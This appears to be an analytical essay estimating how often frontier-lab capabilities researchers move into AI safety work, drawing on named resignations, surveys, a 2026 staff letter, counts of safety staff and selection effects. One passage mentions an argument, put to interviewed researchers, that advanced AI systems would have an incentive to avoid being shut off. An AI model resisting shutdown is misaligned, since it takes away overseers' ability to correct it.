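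Jacob Hilton went from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment. At OpenAI he co-authored a 2020 paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm with Schulman and others. A year later he co-authored *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Going by the first paper, he moved to safety work when he joined the nonprofit, but *TruthfulQA* suggests he may have done so while still at OpenAI. Classifying him year by year, as Jurowetzki and colleagues did with academics, would probably put the change before his departure.

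| Person and last relevant lab job | Left | Stated reason | Public protest on leaving or soon after? | Next work | Is it a switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman, alignment lead at OpenAI after years in reinforcement learning | August 2024 | To focus on alignment | No | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab | Only without a one-year minimum |
| Jacob Coxon, pretraining at Anthropic | September 2026 | Labs are racing towards self-improving AI | Yes | Campaigning, plans to join a nonprofit | Not yet |
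| Shaya Zarkesh, research infrastructure at Anthropic | About August 2026 | Doubted that Anthropic made the world better | Yes, three months later | Unknown | None documented |
| Jeff Wu, alignment at OpenAI after work on GPT-3 | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic, which he has since left | Yes, if internal transfers count |
| Jacob Hilton, reinforcement learning and truthfulness at OpenAI | Early 2023 | Unknown | No | Alignment Research Center | Yes, if his last OpenAI work was capabilities work |
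| Joe Benton, safety at Anthropic | August 2026 | Companies are racing to build superhuman machines | Yes | METR | No, already in safety work |
| David Robinson, safety reports at OpenAI | About 1 October 2026 | Poor safety culture | Yes | Unknown | No, already in safety work |
| Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, interpretability at Google DeepMind | Autumn 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, if interpretability is safety work |
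| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance research at OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost confidence in the company's leaders | Yes | Started a forecasting group | No, already in safety work |
| Miles Brundage, policy research at OpenAI | 2024 | To work outside the industry | No | Founded AVERI | No, already in governance |
| Mrinank Sharma, safeguards at Anthropic | February 2026 | Wanted work that fitted his values | Partly | Planned to study poetry | No, he left safety work |

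### From cases to a rate

The table shows that some capabilities researchers do switch to safety work, with a likely internal transfer (Wu), a brief move to another lab's safety work (Schulman) and a possible move to a nonprofit (Hilton). None of the three is known for a dramatic resignation. The two capabilities researchers who did protest, Coxon and Zarkesh, had no documented safety job by the end of November. But they had been out of their jobs for only about three months, and five people are too few to show that protest makes a switch less likely.

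The share of people in the table who switched to safety work doesn't show how common switching is, because each person was included for being famous, outspoken or easy to trace. Suppose ten capabilities staff at a lab resign publicly and two of them take safety jobs, while another 60 move to safety work quietly. A journalist who finds all ten public resigners and three of the quiet switchers has 13 names, of whom five, or 38%, switched. In fact 62 people switched, which is 6.2% of capabilities staff if the lab had 1,000 and 1.2% if it had 5,000, and the journalist's list would be the same in either case.

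Internal transfers, which are missing from the table, could matter more than all the resignations that made the news. If Zarkesh's "substantial number" means only 30 people, and they stay in safety work for a year, one staffing decision at one company would have moved several times as many people as all the switches in the table.

Worry about AI is also a poor predictor of who leaves. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and most of them presumably still work there. Some of those who stay have influence. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. This partly supports Expert 8's view that risk-aware people can do good in a lab without switching to safety work, although employees have a reason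 to overestimate their own influence.

The cases provide even less evidence about p in the break-even condition, because none of the five capabilities researchers in the table is on record as having joined a lab planning to switch. Schulman helped found his lab, Zarkesh joined Anthropic because he believed in its premise, and Coxon mostly expected governments to deal with the problem.

People who planned to switch to safety work but stayed in capabilities have no reason to announce it. Even a straightforward decision to stay rarely becomes public. Coxon turned down his friend's advice to leave pretraining, and this became public only because he later resigned.

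## What surveys and the size of the safety field can tell us

Surveys could reach people who planned to switch to safety work but stayed in capabilities. Surveys of capabilities staff can measure their stated willingness to do safety work, and surveys of safety staff can measure what share of them used to work on capabilities. Recording actual moves requires surveying the same people again later. Published evidence on willingness is fairly easy to find, but there is much less on past jobs and actual moves.

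### Willingness among AI researchers in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the future of AI and its risks. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, a similar conference, and the other five on recommendation. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises some of the results alongside other surveys from the period.

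The invitation offered payment and didn't mention AI safety, which should have kept people already worried about it from dominating the sample. But Gates recalls that fewer than 5% of the conference authors agreed to take part, and thought the low response rate favoured friendly, sociable people who had time to spare or wanted the money.

During the interviews, Gates presented two arguments for worrying about advanced AI. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the other was that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Gates then asked many of the researchers, in varying words, whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who gave some kind of answer, 13 (24%) were potentially interested and three others already worked on it.

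The 24% is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never arrive. If none of the other 42 would have been interested, the share falls to 13%.

Even the 13 weren't offering to change careers. Almost all said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Gates came to think that many researchers were really considering whether they had room for an alignment project close to their existing work, which they could do without changing jobs.

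Agreeing with the arguments made little difference to people's interest in alignment work. Among the 50 people with a recorded view on both questions, 32% of those who accepted the first argument were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who didn't. This is weak evidence, because the second group had only 13 people and Gates had chosen whom to ask, but it is a reason not to treat concern about AI as a measure of willingness to work on alignment.

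Gates emailed 86 interviewees in late July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, and 82 (95%) replied. The email contained three yes-or-no questions: whether Gates could publish an anonymous transcript, whether the interview had a lasting effect on the person's beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of those who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported new actions.

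None of the questions were about changing jobs. A "new action" could be anything from reading a paper to joining a safety team, so at most 15% had switched to safety work because of the interview by then, and it may well be that none had.

None of the 12 people who took new actions had expressed interest in alignment work during the interview. Of the 13 who had, 11 answered the follow-up question. If the 12 were a random sample of the 82 people who replied, there would be about a one in six chance that the sample included none of those 11. The result could easily be luck, but it doesn't support the idea that people who express interest go on to act.

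The sample also looks very different from the staff of a frontier lab. Sixty-six of the 97 worked only in academia and 38 were PhD students, while 28 had some position in industry. Only about 40% had heard of AI alignment, but the interviews were done months before ChatGPT was released, and almost every pretraining researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI today has probably heard of alignment. A PhD student can also add an alignment project without changing employer or taking a pay cut, whereas a pretraining engineer would have to change teams or leave. The interviews are useful as history, but they can't be used to estimate how many lab staff in 2026 would be willing to move to safety work.

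In early 2021, AI Safety Support asked people interested in the field what would help them. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, respondents in industry were much more likely than academics to want jobs, internships and fellowships, while academics wanted reading lists and project ideas. The survey's organiser estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so the sample was hardly typical of industry.

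In a survey of 61 people by AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, the vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. The survey didn't measure how many got one.

### What happens to people who try

More recent interviews show why people who intend to enter AI safety may not end up working in it. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter the field, and to seven organization leaders and recruiters. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, government and healthcare. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change.

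One interviewee went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Others couldn't tell what employers were looking for. Five people on the hiring side described values questions, such as which events a candidate had attended, that tested familiarity with the AI safety community more than professional skill. Seven interviewees complained about the lack of useful feedback after a rejection, and seven of the professionals had come to feel they couldn't keep investing in the move. Money was another barrier because much of the entry-level work is unpaid or poorly paid.

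Competition for these jobs is intense. One organization received 670 applications for a single position. Many applications in the field are now machine-written, so there were fewer serious applicants than that. Still, one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance immediately.

These interviews don't give a success rate. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same team about hiring problems in AI safety, which probably attracted people with complaints. The team also didn't separate people who had entered the field from people still trying to. The 18 are not a sample of capabilities researchers, who would face some of these barriers but not others.

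MATS Research, which runs the fellowship programme that supplied many of the people in Clay's dataset, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that technical safety organizations are short of senior people who can supervise others, so they prefer to hire people who need little supervision. When judging candidates, they most trust their own experience of working with the person, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they know. An experienced pretraining researcher would probably need little supervision, but one with no contacts in safety could struggle to provide that kind of evidence.

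MATS Research also describes a route open mainly to people already inside a lab. Frontier labs distinguish safety research from the engineering needed to build safety measures into their products. They fill the engineering roles largely from their existing workforce, because the work requires knowledge of the company's systems and usually years of experience. An engineer who takes such a role could be making an internal transfer to safety work. However, these engineers also have to preserve a model's ability to code and follow instructions, so some of the jobs would be as hard to classify as post-training.

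Both sets of interviews matter to the break-even condition. If outsiders have little chance of getting safety work directly, q is low, which makes the career-capital plan look better. The internal route would raise p for people at labs. But the professionals also described reluctance to hire outsiders with long-established careers elsewhere, which would lower p if it extends to former lab staff. Neither set of interviews is detailed enough to show which effect is larger.

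### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

Much better evidence of concern among lab staff appeared on 28 July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 people had signed at launch. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day.

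Andrew Trask compared the signatures that evening with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the results:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

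These shares are a minimum for how many employees are concerned, since some who agreed with the statement presumably never saw it or didn't want to sign. They are almost no evidence of how many would switch to safety work. Signatories asked for preparations in case AI development needs to slow down, not for a slowdown now. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so signing carried little risk for most employees. Even so, about a quarter of the signatories at launch chose anonymity.

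Many signatories weren't doing capabilities work. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the launch-day list with employers and, for many people, job titles. The list includes the technical lead for pretraining data at OpenAI, but also alignment researchers at several companies, a recruiter and an account executive. Many signatories gave their title only as "Member of Technical Staff" or left it out.

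John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, is at the top of the list of signatories. He had tried alignment work at Anthropic and left it, so his signature shows that someone can share the letter's concern while holding a senior job at a company that builds AI models. Jacob Coxon signed and resigned six weeks later. Bilal Chughtai, Josh Engels and Robert O'Callahan also signed, and all three left their jobs that autumn. That makes four known departures among 867 named signatories, none of them a documented switch from capabilities to safety work.

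The list has a fixed date and includes people who stay as well as people who leave, so someone could follow the named capabilities staff on it for several years and measure what share switch to safety work. People concerned enough to sign under their own names probably resemble those who join a lab planning to switch more than a lab's whole staff does, though the group would still include many who never had such a plan.

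### Where safety staff used to work

Another approach is to find out what people in safety jobs did before. None of the surveys and interviews described above measured how many safety staff came from capabilities teams, but some organizations publish short staff biographies.

Of these, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, comes closest to having a capabilities background. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws, then did safety work at OpenAI. The scaling-law research was for forecasting progress in deep learning, so it is a borderline case of capabilities work. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR in autumn 2025, according to The Org's *Tom Cunningham*, a third-party profile. He was an economist before becoming a data scientist at OpenAI, and his work there may have had nothing to do with making its models more capable.

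Four other METR biographies mention no job at a frontier lab. METR's *Josh Clymer* lists earlier safety research and a job at the Center for AI Safety, and METR's *Rajiv Dattani* lists a past role as a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. METR's *Emma Abele* lists a background in fluid mechanics and education, and MATS's *Megan Kinniment* lists time at two research institutes.

Three biographies of Redwood Research employees are similar. The chief executive came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organization, according to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*. MATS's *Alex Mallen* mentions EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The third biography, from Redwood Research, lists a background mainly in machine learning, alignment, software engineering, mathematics, trading and robotics, without naming a lab.

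Two of the nine people had worked at a frontier lab, and none had clearly come from a capabilities team. They aren't a random sample, some of the biographies are old, and such short ones can easily leave out a job. Even in a random sample of nine, finding no clear cases would be compatible with a true share as high as 28%. A proper sample would need far more people and should include staff from the UK AI Security Institute, one of the field's largest employers, and Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo's team page lists staff by job title, so someone would have to look up their careers elsewhere.

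### From a share of safety staff to a switching rate

Even a perfect survey of safety staff would not give the switching rate. It would show what share of safety staff came from capabilities work, while the switching rate is the share of capabilities staff who go into safety work. Converting one into the other requires the size of both groups:

switching rate = (share of safety staff with a capabilities past × number of safety staff) / number of people who have ever done capabilities work

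Suppose 25% of safety staff used to do capabilities work. If the safety field then doubles by hiring new graduates, the share falls to 12.5%, even though the same number of people have switched. If instead the labs double the number of people who have done capabilities work and nobody else switches, the share stays at 25% but the switching rate halves.

The best available estimate of the number of safety staff is from September 2025. A researcher listed 70 organizations doing technical AI safety research, three of them marked as closed, and estimated that the active ones had about 620 full-time staff. The researcher found organizations with an AI tool and estimated their size from their websites. The list covers nonprofits, companies, university groups and the UK AI Security Institute, which had the largest technical staff at 50.

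The figure of 620 probably leaves out many people. One commenter pointed out that the method counts people at AI safety organizations and so misses researchers who do safety work elsewhere. The estimate assigns only 40 technical safety staff to Anthropic, 30 to Google DeepMind and 15 to OpenAI, which makes it a poor basis for counting internal transfers. At least one error inflates the figure, because the list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

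A separate list of organizations working on governance, policy and advocacy adds 489 full-time staff. These jobs count as safety work under the definition used here, but the total is even less certain. A commenter from one organization, which accounts for 25 of the 489, thought perhaps a quarter of its staff did relevant work.

The calculation also needs two assumptions, neither of which comes from data. The first is that a quarter of the 620 came from capabilities teams at frontier labs. The second is that 5,000 people had ever worked on such teams. The rate is then

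0.25 × 620 / 5,000 = 155 / 5,000 = 3.1%

Based on Trask's headcounts, 5,000 seems too low for 2026. The 26,259 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include sales staff, lawyers and all other employees. If only a fifth of them do capabilities work, that is about 5,250 people, and if two-fifths do, it is about 10,500. Neither figure includes former employees or people at other labs. The labs were smaller in September 2025, so 5,000 may fit the date of the safety estimate better.

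| Share of the 620 who came from capabilities teams | Number of people | Rate if 5,000 had ever done capabilities work | If 10,000 had | If 20,000 had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 155 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 310 | 6.2% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 620 | 12.4% | 6.2% | 3.1% |

The figures in the first three rows vary by a factor of about 20, so 3% is an illustration and not an estimate to quote. The bottom row is more informative because it doesn't depend on a guess about where safety staff came from. Even if every technical safety researcher on the list had once done capabilities work, which is certainly false, they would be only 12.4% of 5,000 people. Adding all 489 governance and advocacy staff would raise this to 22%. The safety field is too small to have absorbed a large fraction of the labs' capabilities staff, unless the count misses most of the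 field.

The count could be missing many technical safety staff inside the labs. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 500 between them instead of 85, the technical total would be 1,035, and a quarter of that would be 5.2% of 5,000 people.

The field's growth is also a check on Longterm Wiki's central estimate of about 190 switches a year. The researcher who made the 2025 estimate put the whole field at 400 people in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, an increase of roughly 230 a year. Only about 100 of those were technical safety staff. If 190 people a year had moved from capabilities work, they would have made up most of the growth in the entire field, including its policy institutes and campaign groups, or replaced many people who left. Neither seems likely, although transfers inside the labs could again account for some of the gap.

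These calculations count only people who were in safety work on one date, so they leave out anyone who switched and then left, as Schulman did. If a third of all switchers had left by September 2025, the 155 still there would imply about 233 switches, and the rate would rise from 3.1% to 4.7%. Censoring also affects the calculations, because some of the 5,000 would have been in their jobs for only a few months.

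As with the invented cohort, a rate of 3% doesn't determine p. It would be 31% if 500 of the 5,000 had joined planning to switch and all 155 switchers came from that group, or 62% if the group had only 250 people. Only the 62% figure exceeds the earlier threshold for someone with an even chance of getting safety work directly.

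## Why people who switch are not typical of capabilities staff

Even a perfectly measured switching rate would average over a lab's whole capabilities staff, most of whom never planned to do safety work. Those who switch probably had different reasons for joining, and they could afford to leave. The ones we know about also switched in a way that was visible outside the lab. Some of these selection effects bias an estimate upward and others bias it downward.

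### Who takes the job in the first place

People who think capabilities work is extremely harmful, such as those who agree with 80,000 Hours' Expert 3 or Expert 5, mostly don't apply for it. A lab's capabilities staff should therefore include a smaller share of worried people than the pool it hires from. As a result, the average switching rate will usually underestimate p, the chance that someone who joins planning to switch will do so.

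People who switch can differ greatly from typical capabilities staff. For example, suppose a lab has 2,000 capabilities staff, 100 of whom were already worried about AI risk when they joined.

| Group | People | Switch to safety work | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned when they joined | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 1,900 | 19 | 1% |
| Whole staff | 2,000 | 39 | 2% |

The overall rate is 2%, a tenth of the 20% rate among the concerned staff. In the break-even example, someone with a one-in-ten chance of getting safety work directly needed p to exceed 13%. That person would turn the job down based on the overall rate, but might accept it based on the rate among concerned staff.

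The same numbers can also lead a researcher to overestimate how often concerned staff switch. Only 20 of the 39 switchers were concerned from the start. The other 19 became worried later or moved for another reason, such as a better manager or a more interesting problem. A researcher who assumed that all 39 were concerned from the start would put that group's switching rate at 39%, nearly double the true 20%.

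The 20% also differs from p, because some of the 100 may have joined to help a responsible company stay ahead, with no plan to leave. If 40 of the 100 had a definite plan to switch, and 16 of the 20 concerned switchers came from those 40, p would be 16/40, or 40%.

Any estimate of how often committed people switch should define commitment by something recorded at the start, such as a written plan with a date in it. Rob Wiblin accepts the trade only if the person is actually committed to switching later, and a worried applicant may conclude from this that the people who stayed were never really committed. That reasoning makes switching the only proof of commitment, so 100% of committed people switch by definition.

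The mix of people at a lab changes over time. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, the company grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, and has actively sought people with more typical tech backgrounds and business ambitions. A switching rate measured among its early staff would probably overestimate the rate among its current staff.

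The same caution applies to SignalFire's finding that Anthropic kept 80% of its new employees for two years. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, these were early hires who joined between 2021 and early 2023.

Anthropic also tries to select for commitment to its mission. Dario Amodei told investors that the company had turned down "deeply technically talented" people who didn't fit its culture. Fore (2026) reports that Amodei has worried about AI workers putting money first. Interviewers now ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Two former employees told Axios that this question is new, though posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind suggest some candidates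 heard it in 2025.

This screening should raise the share of concerned people, but candidates' answers would be a bad way to measure that share, because candidates spend money preparing for these interviews and can guess what the company wants to hear. In an unverified post on Blind, one person wrote that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer.

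Parts of the safety community have turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If people who think this now refuse to work there, the worried people who still join will be the ones who trust the company most, and they may be less inclined to leave. A rate based on 2021 recruits could then overstate p for someone equally worried about AI who joins in 2027.

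### Who can afford to leave

People can leave a lab for reasons unrelated to safety. TechRepublic reports that only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper introducing Meta's Llama model still worked at the company, and rivals were competing hard for such researchers. The share of leavers who go into safety work will overstate the whole staff's interest in it if people worried about safety leave more readily than others, and understate it if those people can't afford to leave.

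Equity is one reason people stay. Labs pay partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees own them only after a period of service, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Jacob Coxon told Axios that he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested.

Coxon's case is weaker evidence than it looks that people will give up money on principle, because he still had OpenAI shares from his earlier job. The Standard reports that these could be worth a small fortune if OpenAI goes public in 2027. Someone whose only savings are unvested shares faces a harder choice. In early November, Coxon called his shares "blood money" but said he was keeping them. A few days later, after ridicule on social media, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations.

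Axios presumes that the people who resigned earlier, who had worked at their companies for years, left after their stock vested. If so, the well-known cases are mostly people who had little money to lose by leaving. A study that followed new recruits for only two or three years would miss many such switches.

Nolan wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly offered some staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus equity increases of $20 million or more, to stop them joining Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Few safety nonprofits could match that. According to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026), some researchers fear that AI will automate part of their work and reduce their bargaining power, so they want to secure their finances first. Somebody who expects very powerful AI soon therefore has reasons both to switch quickly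 and to stay for the money.

Nolan reported in June 2025 that Google DeepMind had used noncompete clauses to bar some AI researchers from joining rival firms for six to 12 months, while continuing to pay their salaries. The policy may have changed since. A nonprofit or government institute presumably isn't a rival, so these clauses may not delay a move there. But a researcher who wanted to join Anthropic's alignment team would have to wait as long as one who wanted to join its pretraining team.

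Noncompetes would probably lower a five-year switching rate only slightly. In the invented cohort of 1,000, 15 people moved to another lab's safety team over five years. If those moves were spread evenly, a 12-month wait would push about three of them past the end of the study and reduce the total number of switches from 70 to 67.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at an offer price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates from Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares, that 96% of staff held more than $1 million in equity and nearly 600 people held more than $100 million. A second Mint article, also titled *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), cites investors who put the number with more than $100 million at 400 or more, and gives an average holding of about $44 million.

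The median holding is much smaller than the average. Hill.com estimates that about 2,800 of the 5,300 employees held more than $10 million, which would put the median only a little above that. These figures are all uncertain, because Anthropic's filing doesn't disclose individual holdings and many of the shares haven't vested.

The prospect of a listing seems to have kept people at Anthropic. According to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, a Romanian report of a CNN story, Hill.com's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few had left, because they knew how much it would cost them. His firm tracks private shareholdings, so he is well placed to comment, but he did not test this explanation. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the possibility that the listing would lead employees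 to leave.

Both could be right about different people. Weinberg reports that someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have, on average, about $66 million once the options vested. A person who can sell even a tenth of that could take a low-paid or unpaid safety job for the rest of their career. A recent recruit with nothing vested has a strong reason to stay.

It is too early to see which effect is larger, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the sale in advance.

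If many employees switch, the early ones will probably go first. They hold most of the wealth, many came from the safety community, and Weinberg writes that many have grown more alarmed about advanced AI. Extrapolating from a burst of switches in 2027 would therefore overestimate how likely the 4,000 or so later recruits are to switch when their own shares vest.

Anthropic's donation scheme gives worried employees a more respectable reason to stay. Those who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one. Later recruits can pledge a quarter, with a one-for-one match. A $1 million pledge from an early employee becomes $4 million. If a safety researcher costs, say, $200,000 a year, that pays for 20 years of one researcher's work.

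The scheme covers only vested shares, so staying another year in the job can increase how much someone can give. A capabilities researcher who stays for this reason counts as a failure to switch, and the break-even condition leaves out their donations. The researcher might reasonably disagree with this, at least if the donations go to safety work and do at least as much good as the extra years of capabilities work do harm.

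### Value drift

80,000 Hours' Expert 4 describes how someone might give up the plan to switch even without financial pressure. The person joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn the skills, befriends AI researchers, and comes to appreciate the systems they can build. Eventually the person finds some reason to think the risk is overblown, though they have heard no argument that would have convinced them at the start.

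That last detail distinguishes drift from learning. Someone could join a lab worried, study how the models behave, and find good evidence that alignment is easier than they had feared. This would also stop them from switching and lower p, but it wouldn't be a failure of character or of the plan.

Drift is also easy to confuse with selection. If the people Expert 1 met at the labs already thought alignment would be easy when they arrived, their views didn't drift. Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Hiring could explain that. If 80% of the first 940 employees were worried about AI risk and 20% of the next 4,360 were, the worried share would fall from 80% to 31% even if nobody changed their mind.

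Much of the direct evidence is testimony. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. He worked on safety, so the pressure he describes isn't limited to capabilities jobs. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked on capabilities, recognised his own motivated reasoning only after he left.

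Both of them resigned, which limits what we can learn from their accounts. People notice that their values have drifted only if the drift was incomplete or has reversed, since someone whose values had changed completely would probably say they had learned better.

There is also evidence that people can spend years on capabilities work without becoming complacent about it, contrary to a strong form of the theory. Nicholas Joseph, an early Anthropic employee responsible for training its model, signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development and wrote that a rapid acceleration in capabilities "might be dangerous for society".

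But nobody knows how worried the signatories would have been if they had worked elsewhere. AI also advanced a great deal during those years, which gave everyone more to worry about. And Joseph's example suggests that a low switching rate doesn't have to result from drift, because people can remain worried without leaving their jobs.

None of the surveys described earlier had the design needed for a proper test. Researchers would need to ask recruits in their first week how worried they are, why, and when they intend to leave. They would then repeat the questions every year, including with people who had left, and ask similar people outside the labs the same questions. If concern fell among the lab staff but not in the outside group, that would be evidence of either drift or learning. Reviewers who shared the recruits' original views could then judge whether the new reasons were good.

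Even modest drift would add up. If a share d of people lose the intention to switch each year, the share who still have it after m years is (1 − d)^m. At 10% a year, 73% would still intend to switch after three years, and at 20%, 51% would. If four-fifths of that 51% then found safety work, p would be 41%. In the break-even example, someone with an even chance of getting safety work directly needs 47%. These annual rates are invented, and nobody seems to know whether the real one is nearer 2% or 20%.

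### Which moves become known

Public resignations can be much easier to notice than moves within a company. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views when Axios interviewed him, while a researcher who transfers to an alignment team at the same company may not post anything about it.

Departures from AI companies get attention partly because some of the people leaving seek it. Wiblin argues that AI companies need staff who object loudly and who sometimes quit and speak in public, because the companies fear losing people they need. Unlike a quiet move to safety work, a protest resignation works only if the public hears about it.

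Public profiles don't reliably supply the missing information. TechRepublic names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without updating their profiles. Journalists found out anyway because the competition between the two companies was news. A similar move to a small nonprofit could easily go unreported. Someone who transfers within a lab may keep the same vague title, such as "Member of Technical Staff".

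Non-disparagement terms, like those OpenAI used until 2024, hide why people move more than where they go, because people bound by them can normally still name a new employer. But a former employee who can't criticise a lab has less reason to speak to a journalist, and may also avoid campaigning jobs, where criticism is part of the work. Such terms could therefore prevent some switches as well as hide them.

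Current staff also have reasons to stay silent. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, reportedly after an investigation into leaks, and Wiblin thinks the explanations they received at the time were weak. Whatever the real reason, their former colleagues may now be less willing to tell outsiders who has moved to which team.

The effect on an estimate depends on who is easier to trace. If s is the true switching rate, a is the chance of tracing someone who switched, and b is the chance of tracing someone who didn't, then

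observed rate = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

If the true rate of switching is 2%, a study that traces 60% of switchers and 20% of everyone else will report 5.8%. With those tracing rates reversed, it will report 0.7%. Research based on published papers probably overestimates the rate, because the labs restrict publication.

Using job titles to identify switches causes a different error. A person who transfers without a change of title still appears in the data, but is counted as having stayed. If half of all switches happen this way, a true rate of 2% is measured as 1%.

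### Would they have done safety work anyway?

Even if somebody measured p correctly, the career-capital plan could still be bad, because a person who switches after three years might have found safety work in the first year and been just as good at it.

Former lab staff may do well in safety work for reasons unrelated to their time at the lab. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that academics with more influential work were more likely to move into industry. If frontier labs also attract the strongest researchers, their former staff will tend to outperform colleagues in safety organizations even if they learned nothing there.

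The right comparison is with similar people who went straight into safety work, or tried to. Ideally, everyone in the study would have had offers from both a capabilities team and a safety organization at about the same time, and would have been about equally skilled and worried about AI risk. Data on offers is hard to collect in large numbers, so a more practical study would match people on experience, earlier work and stated plans. It would have to follow everyone who started on each path, including those who never reached safety work.

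To see why the last condition matters, suppose that 100 people start at a lab, 100 similar people look for safety work directly, and a researcher follows both groups for ten years.

| | Started at a lab | Looked for safety work directly |
|---|---|---|
| People who did safety work | 30 | 60 |
| Years of safety work each | 7 | 10 |
| Value of each year | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total value | 315 | 600 |

Across each whole group, going direct produced nearly twice as much as the lab route, before subtracting any harm from the capabilities work. Comparing only the people in safety jobs would suggest the opposite, because the former lab staff do work worth 50% more per year. The result depends on how hard it is to get into safety work directly. If only 20 of the second group had found safety work, their total would have been 200, and the lab route would have produced more.

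A fair comparison should also count any good done by the 70 who stayed in capabilities work. 80,000 Hours' Expert 10 regards employees as part of an organisation's "conscience" and thinks criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer. Expert 4 is more sceptical and would take a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if it were very senior.

Measuring the value of a year of safety work would be harder than tracing careers. Citation counts favor popular topics and leave out unpublished work, which includes much governance work. Reviewers could rate samples of people's work without knowing where they had trained, and employers could say whether they would hire the person again. Both measures are crude, but they would apply equally to both groups.

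A study might start with Clay's dataset of AI safety fellows, since everyone in it had shown an interest in safety before taking their current job. Only about 30 of the fellows were working at frontier labs outside the dedicated safety teams, so the study would probably need to add fellows from several more years.

The labs could run a stronger test by comparing applicants who narrowly passed the final interview with those who narrowly failed. The two groups should be nearly alike, so the job would probably explain much of any later difference. However, the result would apply only to borderline candidates, and the labs have little reason to share the records.

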